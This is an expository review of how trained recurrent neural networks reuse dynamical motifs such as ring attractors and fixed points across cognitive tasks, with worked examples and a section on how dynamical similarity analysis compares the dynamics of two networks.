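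On a loop like this, every memory eventually drifts to the same angle, unless it starts exactly at the unstable point. To estimate the effect, suppose that a memory at angle φ from the stable point drifts towards it at speed ε sin φ, the simplest flow with one stable and one unstable point on a circle. A memory that starts at 90 degrees takes 0.32/ε seconds to drift 18 degrees, the largest error that still counts as correct. It stays within that error for the full 1.6 seconds if ε is at most 0.2 per second. A network at this limit would pass every trial that starts at 90 degrees, but if it had to wait ten seconds, its answer would be wrong by 75 degrees. We therefore can't tell from good performance on the task whether the network has a true ring.

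The studies also differ on the centre. Driscoll and colleagues report a stable fixed point for the context period in the two-task network described below, whereas Marraffa and colleagues found an unstable one with two expanding directions, from which trajectories spread out to the loop. Without a stimulus, a network should stay at a stable centre indefinitely, but its state should eventually leave an unstable one and settle on the loop, where it would represent a direction that was never shown. Running each network under the context input for much longer than 700 milliseconds would show whether its centre is stable.

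### Where two tasks part and rejoin

Driscoll and colleagues then trained a network on two tasks, MemoryPro and MemoryAnti. In MemoryAnti the correct response is opposite to the stimulus, so a stimulus at 30 degrees requires a response at 210. Only the rule input differs between the two tasks.

They interpolated between the two rule inputs in each period. In the context period, the central point and the ring persisted throughout. In the stimulus period, each intermediate rule gave two stable fixed points with an unstable one between them. The unstable point moved smoothly through state space as the rule changed. The network's state moved away from this point towards a different stable point in each task.

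In the memory and response periods, MemoryPro and MemoryAnti trials come back together on the same ring, where the state's position depends on the response direction. A MemoryAnti trial with a stimulus at 30 degrees should therefore reach nearly the same position as a MemoryPro trial with a stimulus at 210 degrees. In MemoryAnti, the network computes the opposite direction while the stimulus is still on, then stores that response direction through the memory period.

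The one-unit network from earlier, x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t) + u), can split in the same way. Suppose the state starts at 0, and u is +0.1 under one rule and −0.1 under the other. Under both rules, the network has two stable points with an unstable point between them. The unstable point is at −0.10 under the first rule, so the state starts above it and moves to the upper stable point. Under the second rule it is at +0.10, so the state starts below it and moves to the lower stable point. No bifurcation occurs as u varies between these two values.

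In the trained network, the rule can act in two ways. During the context period, it slightly shifts the central point, which also shifts the starting state. During the stimulus period, it shifts the unstable point. The outcome depends on where the starting state lies relative to the boundary.

Marraffa and colleagues found good evidence for this in a 100-unit network that has to report the sign of one of two inputs and ignore the other. The network had stable fixed points for both answers at every input strength they examined. The relevant input moved the unstable fixed point between them, which changed how much of the state space led to each answer. At one weak input strength, the input directly pushed the state towards the wrong answer, but the state still reached the right one because it had started on the correct side of the boundary between the two regions.

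### What a disturbance should do at each stage

Under this account, the effect of a disturbance depends on the period in which it occurs. The predictions for each period follow from the fixed points and are untested except where a source is named.

If the central point is stable, a small push to the network's state during the context period should have no lasting effect, because the state returns to that point before the stimulus arrives. The network should also recover from small pushes during the stimulus period, because the stimulus keeps driving the state toward the right place. In the two-task network, however, a push across the unstable point should turn a MemoryPro trial into a MemoryAnti trial, so the response would be wrong by about 180 degrees. Intermediate errors should be rare.

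In the memory period, the direction of a push to the network's state matters more than its size. A moderate push away from the ring should fade, while a push along the ring should last until the response and shift it by the same angle. For example, pushing the memory from 30 to 50 degrees should produce a response at 50 degrees.

Switching the rule input in the middle of a trial would be a stricter test. A switch during the memory period should make almost no difference, because both tasks share the ring and the state already represents the response. During the stimulus period, the outcome should depend on when the switch comes. In the one-unit network, the state under u = +0.1 goes from 0 to 0.0997, then 0.291, then 0.592. Switching to u = −0.1 after the first step reverses the outcome, because the state is just below the new unstable point at 0.1003, although the state takes eight more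 steps to fall below zero. Switching one step later does not change the outcome, because the state is already above the unstable point.

Damage to the go mechanism should leave the memory intact but prevent the network from using it. Driscoll and colleagues observed this in a 15-task network, where silencing one cluster of units hardly affected the fixed points of the stimulus period but largely stopped the ring from rotating.

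The lasting effect of small pushes provides further support. *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator* (Hazelden, 2026) multiplied the Jacobians along the trajectory to calculate how a small push at one time step changes the state at every later step. In a 256-unit network trained on the same family of 15 tasks, long delays accounted for 35% of the total squared effect in MemoryPro, but only 1.7% in ReactPro, where the network responds to the stimulus immediately. Before training, the share was about 0.05% in both tasks. Training therefore created long-lasting sensitivity mainly in the memory task, as expected of a ring. These figures combine pushes in all directions, so they do not show that the lasting ones lie along the ring. The method also relies on a linear approximation that holds only for small pushes, so it cannot predict what happens when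 a push carries the state over a boundary.

### What the fixed points leave open

Fixed points describe where the state is heading better than they describe how it gets there. A stimulus may last only 200 milliseconds, and the state may still be moving when the stimulus ends. The response also has a transient, which training allows because Driscoll and colleagues did not penalise errors in the first 100 milliseconds after the go signal.

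The eigenvalues and the trajectory together don't determine how a network responds to a disturbance. Hazelden illustrates this with two linear systems that match in both but respond differently. For instance, suppose x keeps 0.9 of its value at each step and y keeps 0.8. In the first system, x also receives half of y, and in the second it does not. If y starts at zero in ordinary trials, it stays there, so the connection from y to x has no effect and the two systems behave identically. But if a disturbance adds 1 to y, after five steps x has changed by 1.31 in the first system and not at all in the second.

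Driscoll and colleagues also trained their networks with noise in the inputs and in every unit, but the fixed points describe only the noise-free flow, not the distribution of errors. Noise should cause drift equally in either direction on a true ring, while on the slow loop that Marraffa and colleagues describe, the state should also tend to drift towards the stable point. Measuring errors after different delays could show whether a network has a true ring or a slow loop.

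The largest open question is why an input recruits the right motif. Interpolation shows that removing the fixation input rotates the ring, and that changing the rule moves an unstable fixed point to the side of the network's state that the task requires. It doesn't explain why the trained weights give these inputs these effects. Combinations of inputs are even harder to explain. Yang and colleagues had earlier found that a network can perform a task it was never trained on if it receives a suitable sum of the rule inputs for other tasks. Driscoll and colleagues leave open why this works, but they expect the answer to depend on how inputs reshape the space between fixed points as well as on the points themselves.

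In *A theory of multi-task computation and task selection*, Marschall, Clark and Litwin-Kumar (2026) analyse how a recurrent network can switch flexibly between many tasks. In its published assessment of the paper, *eLife* called the evidence solid but noted that reviewers had questions about the effect of transients and about whether inputs can switch the network between tasks.

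## What shows that motifs are reused across tasks?

In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained recurrent networks of 256 units on 20 tasks, most of them common in animal experiments, such as remembering a direction or comparing two stimuli. In the network they examined most closely, the units formed about 15 clusters, each active in its own subset of tasks. Silencing one cluster impaired performance on the tasks that require a response opposite to the stimulus. Silencing either of two other clusters impaired decisions about one of the network's two stimulus channels, or modalities.

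Clusters alone don't show that a network is compositional. Yang and colleagues pointed out that a network could give every task a private cluster and reuse nothing, or could reuse parts that are each spread over all its units. They got more direct evidence by doing arithmetic with rule inputs. In the task names that Driscoll and colleagues later used, the combination

DelayAnti + MemoryPro − DelayPro

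made the network perform MemoryAnti. (The Delay tasks keep the stimulus on until the response, so MemoryPro minus DelayPro leaves roughly "remember".) Other combinations of the same rules failed. The arithmetic also failed for a family of tasks that ask whether two successive stimuli match.

The study left open what the units in a cluster do together, and why losing them harms some tasks and spares others.

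### Fifteen tasks, 144 networks

Driscoll and colleagues looked for the dynamics behind the clusters. They kept 15 of the 20 tasks and trained three networks for each of 48 combinations of design and training settings. For each network they built the variance matrix, which records how strongly each unit's activity depends on the stimulus in each task period.

Sorting the matrix revealed blocks of units that were active together in periods with similar computational demands, even across different tasks. Response periods, for example, split into two groups that involved different units. In a reaction task, the stimulus and response come together, so the network has to turn new information into an answer immediately, whereas in a memory task it only has to output an answer it already has.

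Some task periods did not cluster with any others. ReactAnti, which requires an immediate response away from the stimulus, had its own cluster. So did ReactMatch2Sample, in which the network responds only if the second of two stimuli has the same direction as the first, and ReactNonMatch2Sample, in which it responds only if the second has the opposite direction. Mostly the same tasks had their own clusters across the 48 settings.

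The blocks might have come from the inputs rather than from learning, since similar inputs in two task periods will drive similar units in any network. To check this, the researchers computed the correlation between every pair of task periods within each network and compared these lists of correlations across networks. The lists don't depend on which unit does what, so they can be compared between networks with different units. The lists from trained networks were more similar to one another than to those from untrained networks. The rule inputs also carried no information about which tasks were related, because each task had its own input line and all the lines were orthogonal.

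Overlap in the matrix doesn't establish reuse, so the researchers also compared fixed points.

### A pair that shares a motif and a pair that apparently does not

In ReactCategoryPro and ReactCategoryAnti, the network sees two stimuli in succession and has to decide whether the direction of each is below or above 180 degrees. In the Pro version it responds if both directions are on the same side, and in the Anti version if they are on opposite sides. Until the second stimulus arrives, both tasks therefore require the network to categorise the first stimulus and remember the category.

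At the end of the context period, the network's state was in nearly the same place for both tasks, and the same stimulus then moved it in nearly the same direction. When Driscoll and colleagues interpolated between the two rule inputs, an unstable fixed point moved smoothly from its position in one task to its position in the other and kept its stability properties. Its repelling direction was roughly perpendicular to the category boundary, so it pushed the state to one side or the other. During the memory period, both tasks used the same two point attractors, which stored the category but not the exact angle.

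DelayAnti and ReactPro gave the opposite result. DelayAnti requires a delayed response away from the stimulus, while ReactPro requires an immediate response towards it. Their states started far apart and moved in different directions. The directions that captured most of the activity in one task captured little in the other. Along the interpolation, the relevant fixed point jumped to a new location and the largest eigenvalue crossed 1.

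This contrast shows that not everything inside a single network looks shared. But the researchers chose two pairs near the extremes. When they plotted all pairs of tasks by the distance between starting states and the angle between first steps, the pairs formed a continuum, with no gap between those that share a motif and those that don't. DelayAnti and ReactPro also differ in both direction and timing, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference separates them. Also, a break along one path doesn't rule out a shared motif.

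### What happens when units are silenced

If a cluster of units implements a motif, silencing the cluster should impair every task that uses the motif and no others. Driscoll and colleagues tested this prediction in six cases in a network of 128 units, setting the output of the chosen units to zero for the whole trial. They then searched for the fixed points again.

| Silenced motif | Example of an affected task | Example of a spared task or period |
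|---|---|---|
| Delayed response | MemoryPro, response period | MemoryPro, stimulus period |
| Anti stimulus | MemoryAnti | MemoryPro |
| Modality 1 | IntegrationModality1 | IntegrationModality2 |
| Modality 2 | IntegrationModality2 | IntegrationModality1 |
| Category memory | ReactCategoryPro | IntegrationModality1 |
| Continuous memory | IntegrationModality1 | ReactCategoryPro |

In the two integration tasks, the network compares the strengths of two successive stimuli in one modality and responds towards the stronger.

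The last two rows are the most informative. Silencing the category-memory units impaired performance on a category task but not on an integration task, and silencing the continuous-memory units had the opposite effect. General damage, such as a drop in the network's overall activity, would not produce both results. The same reasoning applies to the two modalities.

The new search for fixed points explains why lesions impaired some tasks and not others, which Yang and colleagues had not explained. The fixed points used in the impaired tasks had moved or changed stability, while those used in the other tasks had hardly changed. After the anti-stimulus lesion, for example, the fixed points for MemoryPro stayed close to their original positions in every period.

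These lesions show which units a computation needs, but they don't by themselves show that two impaired tasks share a motif, because one cluster could support two separate motifs under two rule inputs. Showing that also requires the interpolation results. The match between clusters and motifs is imperfect, since each of the two memory lesions silenced two neighbouring clusters. The test also doesn't work for tanh networks, which have no clusters of units to silence.

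### Learning a new task with old motifs

Reuse should also make a new task easier to learn when the network already has its parts.

Driscoll and colleagues tested whether networks reuse motifs by training them on other tasks and then teaching them MemoryAnti. During this second stage, they froze every parameter except the weights from the new task's rule input. There is one such weight per unit, so in a network with 256 units, 20 inputs and 3 outputs, training could change only 256 of about 71,700 parameters.

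Training only the new weights is a severe restriction because the rule input stays on throughout the trial, so these weights only add a constant to each unit's total input. In the one-unit network from earlier, x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t) + u), changing u can move or remove fixed points. But tanh(2x + u) increases with x for every u, so under a constant input the state always moves in one direction until it settles. No value of u makes the state alternate between high and low, so the network can't learn alternation by adjusting u alone. Changing the self-connection from 2 to −2, with u = 0, makes the state alternate between +0.957 and −0.957.

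The researchers compared four kinds of preparation, with five networks for each.

| Trained beforehand on | Relevant motifs already learned | Learning of MemoryAnti |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 other tasks | anti stimulus, memory | fast |
| DelayAnti and MemoryPro | anti stimulus, memory | about as fast and as good |
| DelayPro and MemoryPro | memory only | slow and variable |
| Nothing | none | much slower, or failed |

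The comparison between the second and third rows is the strongest evidence in the study because it controls for general skills. Networks in both rows had learned to wait for the go signal and to use their outputs, as any trained network does, and these skills could speed up later learning without any reuse of motifs. Both had learned two tasks, one of them MemoryPro, but they differed in whether the other task required a response away from the stimulus.

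The fixed points are consistent with the learning speeds. Networks that had learned DelayAnti and MemoryPro reused the stimulus-period fixed points from DelayAnti and the response-period fixed points from MemoryPro. Networks that hadn't learned an anti task had to make a new stimulus-period motif, separated by a bifurcation from the one for DelayPro, but they still reused the ring that stores the direction.

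Whether a network uses one motif or two for "towards" and "away" may depend on how it learned them. In the earlier network, which learned MemoryPro and MemoryAnti together, an unstable point moved smoothly between the two tasks during the stimulus period. In this network, which learned the anti task later with its recurrent weights frozen, the stimulus-period path from DelayPro to MemoryAnti was broken.

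In a second example, networks had to choose between two stimuli while ignoring a distracting modality. After learning every task except the version for modality 2, networks learned that version by reusing the stimulus fixed point from modality 1, shifted to a new position. They also reused the plane attractor that stores the strength of the first stimulus.

Driscoll and colleagues then held out each task in turn and compared the results with networks that learned the task alone, with all weights trainable. Nearly every task benefited early in learning, but ReactMatch2Sample and ReactNonMatch2Sample never reached the performance of the fully trainable networks. Both had stood alone in the variance matrix, and both belong to the family for which Yang and colleagues' rule arithmetic failed. Two different tests, in networks from two studies, therefore show limits on reuse in the same family of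 tasks.

ReactAnti also stood alone in the variance matrix, but networks learned it easily either way. Low overlap in the matrix therefore doesn't always mean that transfer will fail. Perhaps some new motifs are easy to reach by adding a constant to each unit.

### Why training leads to sharing

Driscoll and colleagues found that networks still shared motifs when they were nearly ten times larger and had no noise in their inputs or units. Limited capacity therefore can't be the main reason for the sharing, although a small network that has to learn 15 tasks may have no room for a separate ring attractor for each.

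In *The Simplicity Bias in Multi-Task RNNs*, Turner and Barak (2023) offer an explanation based on how training proceeds. They trained networks on pairs of simple tasks. Each task required a particular kind of attractor, such as two fixed points, a cycle or a line, and had its own input and output channels. The inputs had the same statistics throughout.

What the networks learned depended on how the researchers scored them. If both tasks ask for the sign of the last pulse, each trial contains one task, and training ignores the other task's output, the one-unit network is enough. It stores the sign as +0.957 or −0.957, and both outputs can read from the same unit. This solution no longer works if the idle output has to stay at zero, because the same state, +0.957, would have to set an output to 1 during its own task and to 0 during the other task. If both tasks run in the same trial, the network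 has to remember two signs at once, which takes four memories, one for each combination of signs.

In Turner and Barak's networks, when training ignored the idle output, the two tasks' activity overlapped so much that a linear classifier could rarely tell them apart. When training required the idle output to be zero, the attractors separated. Turner and Barak call the preference for the fewest attractors needed to perform the tasks a simplicity bias.

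They trace it to the order in which attractors appear. Early in training the connections are weak, and every state decays to a single resting point, as in the one-unit network when its self-connection is below 1. As training strengthens the connections, one eigenvalue passes 1 and a pair of stable states emerges. From then on, the recurrent dynamics pull the states of both tasks towards that pair. If the network can reduce both errors using this pair, training need not create another. In networks simple enough to plot in two dimensions, each large drop in error coincided with an eigenvalue passing 1. When training ignored idle outputs, one such eigenvalue was enough for any number of tasks from two to six. In the other two settings, the number of these eigenvalues grew with the number of tasks.

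The bias concerns which solution training reaches first. Turner and Barak took networks that had learned separate attractors and kept training them, with added noise, in the setting that favours sharing, but the attractors stayed separate. Training order also had an effect in Yang and colleagues' networks. When they taught tasks one after another, using a technique that protects important weights from change, most units contributed to both of two related decision tasks. Interleaved training had produced many more units that contributed to only one.

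Simplicity alone doesn't produce a set of reusable motifs. Turner and Barak found that a task needing fixed points and a task needing a cycle ended up in similar regions of state space, although the tasks have no obvious part in common. They conclude that modularity may not arise in RNNs without some specific incentive. Driscoll and colleagues' 15 tasks probably provide one. They all use the same outputs, so the network must be in different states whenever two tasks require different responses. On this reading, training merges the dynamics of different tasks except where the tasks require conflicting outputs.

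Output weights also help explain how tasks share a line attractor. Turner and Barak trained networks to respond to an input v with functions such as v, v² or 1 − v. How much two tasks overlapped on the attractor depended more on whether their functions were equally steep at each input than on how close their values were. The functions v and 1 − v are equally steep everywhere, although between 0 and 1 the values of v are much closer to those of v² (a mean squared difference of 1/30, compared with 1/3 for 1 − v). Each task had its own output weights, so the network could store v once and flip the sign when reading it out. Driscoll and colleagues' networks have only one set of output weights, so they have to reverse the direction within their dynamics to produce an opposite response.

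*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) gives another reason for sharing. It proves that any optimal classifier for many tasks must represent the underlying variables in an abstract form. RNNs trained on such tasks developed a shared continuous attractor, a two-dimensional sheet. Each task kept the network from adopting a code that suited only the others. This explains a shared memory well, but is less useful for explaining why networks would recombine a sequence of different motifs.

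Motif sharing may also reflect how researchers train networks more than what the tasks require. According to *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, simplicity bias often makes networks trained on the same task arrive at effectively the same solution, which is a drawback for anyone using them to generate hypotheses about the brain, because the brain may solve the task differently.

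### Did the choice of tasks guarantee the result?

The 15 tasks combine a few ingredients, such as memory, categorisation and responding away from a stimulus, in various ways. A sceptic can object that the networks merely reproduced the structure the designers put in. Driscoll and colleagues partly agree, since they suspect that the tasks' modular structure caused the motifs' modular organisation.

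The objection is weakened by the fact that a network doesn't have to reuse the same dynamics for parts that tasks have in common. A large network could have built a separate ring for every task that needs one, and nothing in the rule inputs or the training objective prevented that. Its reuse of one ring is therefore a finding about learning. Common input and output channels can't fully explain the sharing either, because Turner and Barak removed them and still found shared attractors.

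*A neural circuit framework for economic choice* also found sharing across tasks, in 20 networks trained on five kinds of choice between goods. The networks used largely the same directions in state space for four of the tasks, but nearly orthogonal directions for the fifth, which required working memory because it presented the options one after another. For the four similar tasks, the cue that identified the task became largely redundant. These results concern overlap in activity rather than fixed points, so they are evidence of shared resources more than of shared motifs.

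The design of the tasks may still explain part of the reuse. Driscoll and colleagues divided trials into the periods that the task designers had defined, and looked for reuse at that scale. Turner and Barak note that in such task sets, tasks with similar cognitive demands also tend to have similar inputs and outputs, which makes it hard to separate the two influences. The experiments therefore support only the claim that when tasks have common parts, networks tend to learn and reuse them. They don't show how often tasks outside the laboratory have such parts. A fairer test would use tasks whose common parts the experimenters did not know in advance, and check whether the motifs in a trained network predict which new tasks it will learn quickly.

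### How a network selects a motif

Marschall and colleagues start from the opposite assumption, that tasks have nothing in common. They build their network's weight matrix, rather than training it, as a sum of components, one per task. Each component generates its own low-dimensional dynamics across the same neurons. The network is simple enough that it can be analysed mathematically to show what happens when many computations coexist without sharing parts.

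They compete. The reason is easiest to see in a simplified version with one variable z per task:

dz/dt = (g s − 1) z

Here s is the strength of the task's component and g is the average slope of the neurons' activation function. All tasks share the same g, which falls as the network becomes more active because active neurons approach their maximum rate. Suppose g starts at 1 and two tasks have strengths 2 and 1.5. Activity for both tasks grows at first. The stronger task's activity keeps growing until g falls to 0.5, where its growth rate is zero. The weaker task then has a growth rate of 0.5 × 1.5 − 1 = −0.25, so its activity dies away. The network can carry out only the stronger task, whatever state it starts in.

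Adding tasks makes the problem worse because small accidental overlaps between components add up to irregular, chaotic activity. Above a certain ratio of tasks to neurons, no task dominates. Reusing motifs would ease the problem by reducing the number of components a network needs, but the large noiseless networks suggest that this benefit isn't why training produces sharing.

In this model, a small change in a task's strength can select that task, but a constant input can't, because it changes g equally for all tasks. If the weaker task's strength rises from 1.5 to 2.1, g settles near 0.48 and the other task fades instead. Marschall and colleagues suggest that signals from the thalamus or changes in synaptic strength could do this in a brain.

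The trained networks, by contrast, do select motifs through constant rule inputs. The difference may arise because the model's weights are random and have the same statistics for every neuron. Marschall and colleagues note that distinct populations of neurons, each with its own g, would allow more selective control. Yang and colleagues' network had such populations. For two tasks that each require attending to one modality and ignoring the other, it developed a group of units for each modality and a third group that made the decision in both tasks. The rule input for modality 2 strongly inhibited the units for modality 1, and vice versa. The network thus reused one decision circuit and changed what fed into it. This can't be the only mechanism, because Driscoll and colleagues' tanh networks share motifs without separate groups of units.

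By design, the model excludes parts shared between tasks, so it doesn't contradict the evidence for reuse. Marschall and colleagues describe each "task" as a minimal component of a behaviour, such as what the network does during a delay. That is close to a motif, so their theory may be more useful for explaining how a network switches between motifs than how it switches between whole tasks.

Costacurta, Bhandarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation*, trained a network that can change its component strengths during a trial. A small recurrent network receives the rule input and multiplies each component of a larger network's weights by a number between 0 and 1. In a linear version with orthogonal components, activity along component k follows

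τ dw/dt = −(1 − s) w

where s is the multiplier. With s = 1 the component holds its activity indefinitely, and with s = 0 the activity decays with time constant τ. At s = 0.9 it lasts ten times as long as at s = 0. The small network can therefore turn a memory on or off without adding anything to the larger network's input.

The researchers trained this system on DelayPro, DelayAnti and MemoryPro, froze the larger network, and retrained only the small one on MemoryAnti. The system reached high accuracy more consistently than an ordinary network with low-rank weights whose input connections were all trainable, even though the system had fewer weights to adjust.

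This shows that scaling a fixed set of components is an effective way to learn a new task, but the evidence for motifs is weaker. Costacurta and colleagues examined patterns of activity but did not search for fixed points. In the network they analysed, activity spread into a ring during the stimulus and then decayed during the memory period, unlike the persistent ring in Driscoll and colleagues' networks, although a direction could still be read out. The three earlier tasks also included both of the motifs that MemoryAnti requires. Repeating the experiment without DelayAnti would show whether the system depends on having already learned the anti response or just learns new tasks better.

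## How does dynamical similarity analysis compare two networks?

Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) takes recordings from two systems and returns a number, which should be near zero if the activity in both follows the same rules. It can compare two networks with different units, or a network with a brain, for which researchers have only recorded activity. Interpolation can show that two tasks share a motif inside one network, but it requires the network's equations and can't make either of these comparisons.

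### Why shape is a poor guide

The older way to compare recordings is by their shape. Suppose two networks receive the same inputs, and we put their activity into matrices X and Y, with a row for each time point and a column for each unit. The Procrustes distance is the difference that remains after the best possible rotation or reflection:

min over C of ‖X − YC‖_F

C is an orthogonal matrix, so it preserves lengths and angles. The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Williams, Kunz and colleagues, in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021), developed distances of this kind for surveying large collections of networks.

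Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA). After subtracting each unit's average activity, it is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖_F² / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F)

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two networks using a table for each one of how similar its states are to one another. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) defines CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two tables after they are centred. CKA ranges from 0 to 1 and stays the same if a network's activity is rotated or scaled uniformly.

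Networks with the same dynamics can still score poorly on both measures. Suppose one network's state moves around a circle by 0.1 radians per step, and another's moves in step with it around an oval four times as long as it is wide. Stretching the circle turns every trajectory of the first network into a trajectory of the second, so the two are topologically conjugate, but their CKA is only 0.75.

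A measure of shape can also make the opposite error and miss a difference in dynamics. Suppose one unit follows x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) from a starting value of 1, so that its states are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Another follows x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) from the same start, with inputs of −0.5, −0.25 and −0.125. It passes through the same states, so any measure of shape will rate the two as identical. But if we add 0.1 to both starting values and keep the inputs the same, the second unit retains the full difference of 0.1 after three steps, while the difference in the first has decayed to 0.0125.

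A better measure of shape would not distinguish the two units above, because they do not differ in shape. Cayco Gajic and Pellegrino (2026) argue that existing measures miss important differences between networks because they compare how activity is laid out in state space instead of its intrinsic geometry. Their alternative may well find more differences, but it still compares shapes.

### From a recording to a matrix

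Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, in *Beyond Geometry* (2023), designed DSA to compare the rules behind the activity. The procedure is:

1. Record the activity of both systems at regular intervals.
2. Join each recorded state to copies of the states that came before it.
3. Reduce the result to r coordinates.
4. Fit an r × r matrix A that predicts each time step from the one before.
5. Rotate or reflect one system's matrix to bring it as close as possible to the other's. The remaining difference is the score.

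The Koopman operator justifies describing a nonlinear network with a single matrix. It acts on functions of the state instead of on the state itself. If f is the system's update rule and g is a function of the state, the operator turns g(x) into g(f(x)), the value g will have one step later. This operation is always linear, because the later value of a sum is the sum of the later values.

For example, take the system

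x(t+1) = 0.9x(t)
y(t+1) = 0.5y(t) + x(t)²

The x² term makes the system nonlinear. But if we also keep track of z = x², then z(t+1) = 0.81z(t) and y(t+1) = 0.5y(t) + z(t), so x, y and z together follow a linear rule exactly. Most nonlinear systems would need infinitely many functions like z, so in practice researchers use an approximation. One method, dynamic mode decomposition, fits a matrix that advances the chosen functions by one time step.

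The eigenvalues of the Koopman operator describe what the system does over time. In the one-unit network from earlier, x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t) + u), the sign of the state never changes while u = 0. The operator therefore multiplies the sign function by 1, and this eigenvalue of 1 corresponds to the memory. The eigenvalues also reflect decay and rotation, as they do for a Jacobian. Relabelling the states doesn't change the eigenvalues. For instance, every state kept its sign when we renamed the unit's states y = artanh(x). Ostrow and colleagues base their case for DSA on the fact that conjugate systems have the same Koopman eigenvalues.

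The method still needs a set of functions to track. DSA uses past values of the activity, a technique called delay embedding. To see why past values help, suppose we can record only the horizontal position x of the point moving round the circle. A single reading of 0.5 doesn't reveal whether x is rising or falling, so it can't predict the next one. Two successive readings can, because

x(t+1) = 1.99x(t) − x(t−1)

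This rule is linear, and its matrix has a pair of complex eigenvalues whose angle, 0.1 radians, is the speed of the rotation. The delayed copy has replaced the coordinate we couldn't record. By Takens' theorem, which Ostrow and colleagues cite, one can reconstruct a whole system from a partial recording with enough delays. This is useful in neuroscience because experimenters record only a small fraction of a circuit's neurons.

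In one test, Ostrow and colleagues reduced each network's activity to its 10 main directions of variation, then applied delay embedding with 75 delays, which gave 750 numbers for each time point. They kept the 100 combinations of these numbers that account for most of the variation, so A was a 100 × 100 matrix.

This reduction also rescales the coordinates to have equal variance, which removes the kind of stretching that separated the circle from the oval. If we fit a matrix to each without rescaling, the closest alignment leaves a distance of 0.31. With rescaling, the oval becomes a circle and the distance is zero. Ostrow and Murphy give a noisy version of the same example in *Tutorial 5*, a lesson for a course on comparing brains and networks. Their circle and oval are about 0.001 apart, while a random walk stretched to look like the oval is about 0.10 from both.

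### Choosing the delays and the rank

The user has to choose the number of delays, the spacing between them, and the rank r. A history that is too short can miss a slow pattern. In Ostrow and Murphy's example, a full turn takes about 63 steps, and they recommend 20 delays spaced ten steps apart, which cover about three turns. Longer histories leave fewer usable time points and slow the computation.

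Ostrow and colleagues recommend choosing the settings that predict the activity best. One way is to fit the matrix for many combinations and compare their prediction errors. Another is to use a criterion such as AIC, which penalises extra parameters. On the flip-flop task described below, predictions improved as either setting increased and then levelled off, so the exact choice made little difference to the fit. The rank must be the same for both systems because the last step compares matrices of equal size.

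The settings in the original tests differed widely:

| Test | Delays | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop networks | 75 | 100 |
| Decision systems | 100 | 50 |
| Deformed ring | 10 | 1,000 |
| Ring cut into a line | 10 | 100 |
| Learning rules in convolutional networks | 4 | 45 |
| Learning rules in small networks | 100 | 500 |

### Aligning two matrices

Two networks can use the same dynamics along different directions in their state spaces, so subtracting one matrix from the other would be misleading. DSA looks for the alignment that makes them most alike:

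d(A₁, A₂) = min over C of ‖A₁ − C A₂ Cᵀ‖_F

C is orthogonal, as in the Procrustes distance, but here it appears on both sides of A₂ because a rule for movement consists of positions and arrows that show where the state goes from each position. Multiplying on both sides turns the positions and arrows together. Multiplying on one side would turn only the arrows. If C reversed every arrow, for example, states that used to approach a fixed point would move away from it.

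Take a system whose two coordinates decay independently and one whose coordinates influence each other:

A₁ = diag(0.9, 0.5), and A₂ with rows (0.7, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.7)

The entries of A₁ and A₂ differ by 0.2 in all four places, so the distance without alignment is 0.4. But A₂ multiplies the pattern (1, 1) by 0.9 and the pattern (1, −1) by 0.5, and A₁ scales the two axes by the same factors. Rotating by 22.5 degrees reduces the distance to 0.22, and by 45 degrees reduces it to zero.

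Both matrices in this example are symmetric, meaning that the two coordinates influence each other equally. For symmetric matrices, the DSA distance depends only on the eigenvalues. We can sort each matrix's eigenvalues by size, subtract one list from the other, and take the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The distance from diag(0.9, 0.5) to diag(0.9, 0.7) is therefore 0.2.

For other matrices, the distance can depend on more than the eigenvalues. The two linear systems described earlier both have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.8, but in one of them x also receives half of y, and the distance between their matrices is 0.46. Ostrow, Eisen and Kozachkov explain in *DSA*, their software documentation, that orthogonal alignment compares transients as well as eigenvalues. For users who care only about conjugacy, they offer an option that compares the eigenvalues alone, which would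 give these two systems a distance of zero.

Those two systems behave identically until something disturbs y, so DSA can tell them apart only if the recording contains some noise. Most measures of shape average noise away, but Ostrow and colleagues want a little in the data because the system's reaction to small disturbances makes the fitted matrix more informative.

No formula gives the best C in general, so the software searches for it by gradient descent. Ostrow and colleagues found that the score levelled off after about 200 steps. Because the problem is not convex, the descent may stop at an alignment that isn't the best one, and the score will then be too high.

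Dynamical similarity analysis can also measure the distance as an angle. It treats each matrix as a long list of numbers and measures the angle between the two lists after alignment. The result is between 0 and π and doesn't depend on the overall scale of the matrices' entries.

### The original tests

Ostrow and colleagues first checked that DSA needs both the delays and the linear fit by comparing a GRU with a plain RNN, each trained to produce sine waves at a range of frequencies. The two networks scored as very similar only with the complete method. Comparing only the frequencies present in their activity gave a distance of 1.41 on the scale from 0 to π.

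Ostrow and colleagues next tested whether DSA can identify the same dynamics in different shapes. They trained 240 networks of 50 units on Sussillo and Barak's three-bit memory task, also known as the flip-flop task. The networks covered four architectures and two activation functions. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) had shown that CKA groups networks trained on this task by architecture. Ostrow and colleagues also cite it as evidence that the networks all have the same arrangement of attractors, with eight memories at the corners of a cube.

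They ran every network on the same 64 input sequences and compared all pairs. With Procrustes distance, the networks formed groups, and a linear classifier could identify a network's architecture or activation function with high accuracy. With DSA, the distances were close to zero and the classifier did little better than chance.

A measure that gave every pair a low distance would also pass this test, so the researchers also checked that DSA can tell different dynamics apart. They used three kinds of two-variable system that make decisions in different ways. The first has two point attractors, so it commits to an answer. The second has a line attractor, which adds up evidence and keeps the total. The third has a single point attractor and gradually loses the evidence it has received. The researchers calculated inputs for the second and third kinds that made their average trajectories match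 those of the first, much as with the two units above.

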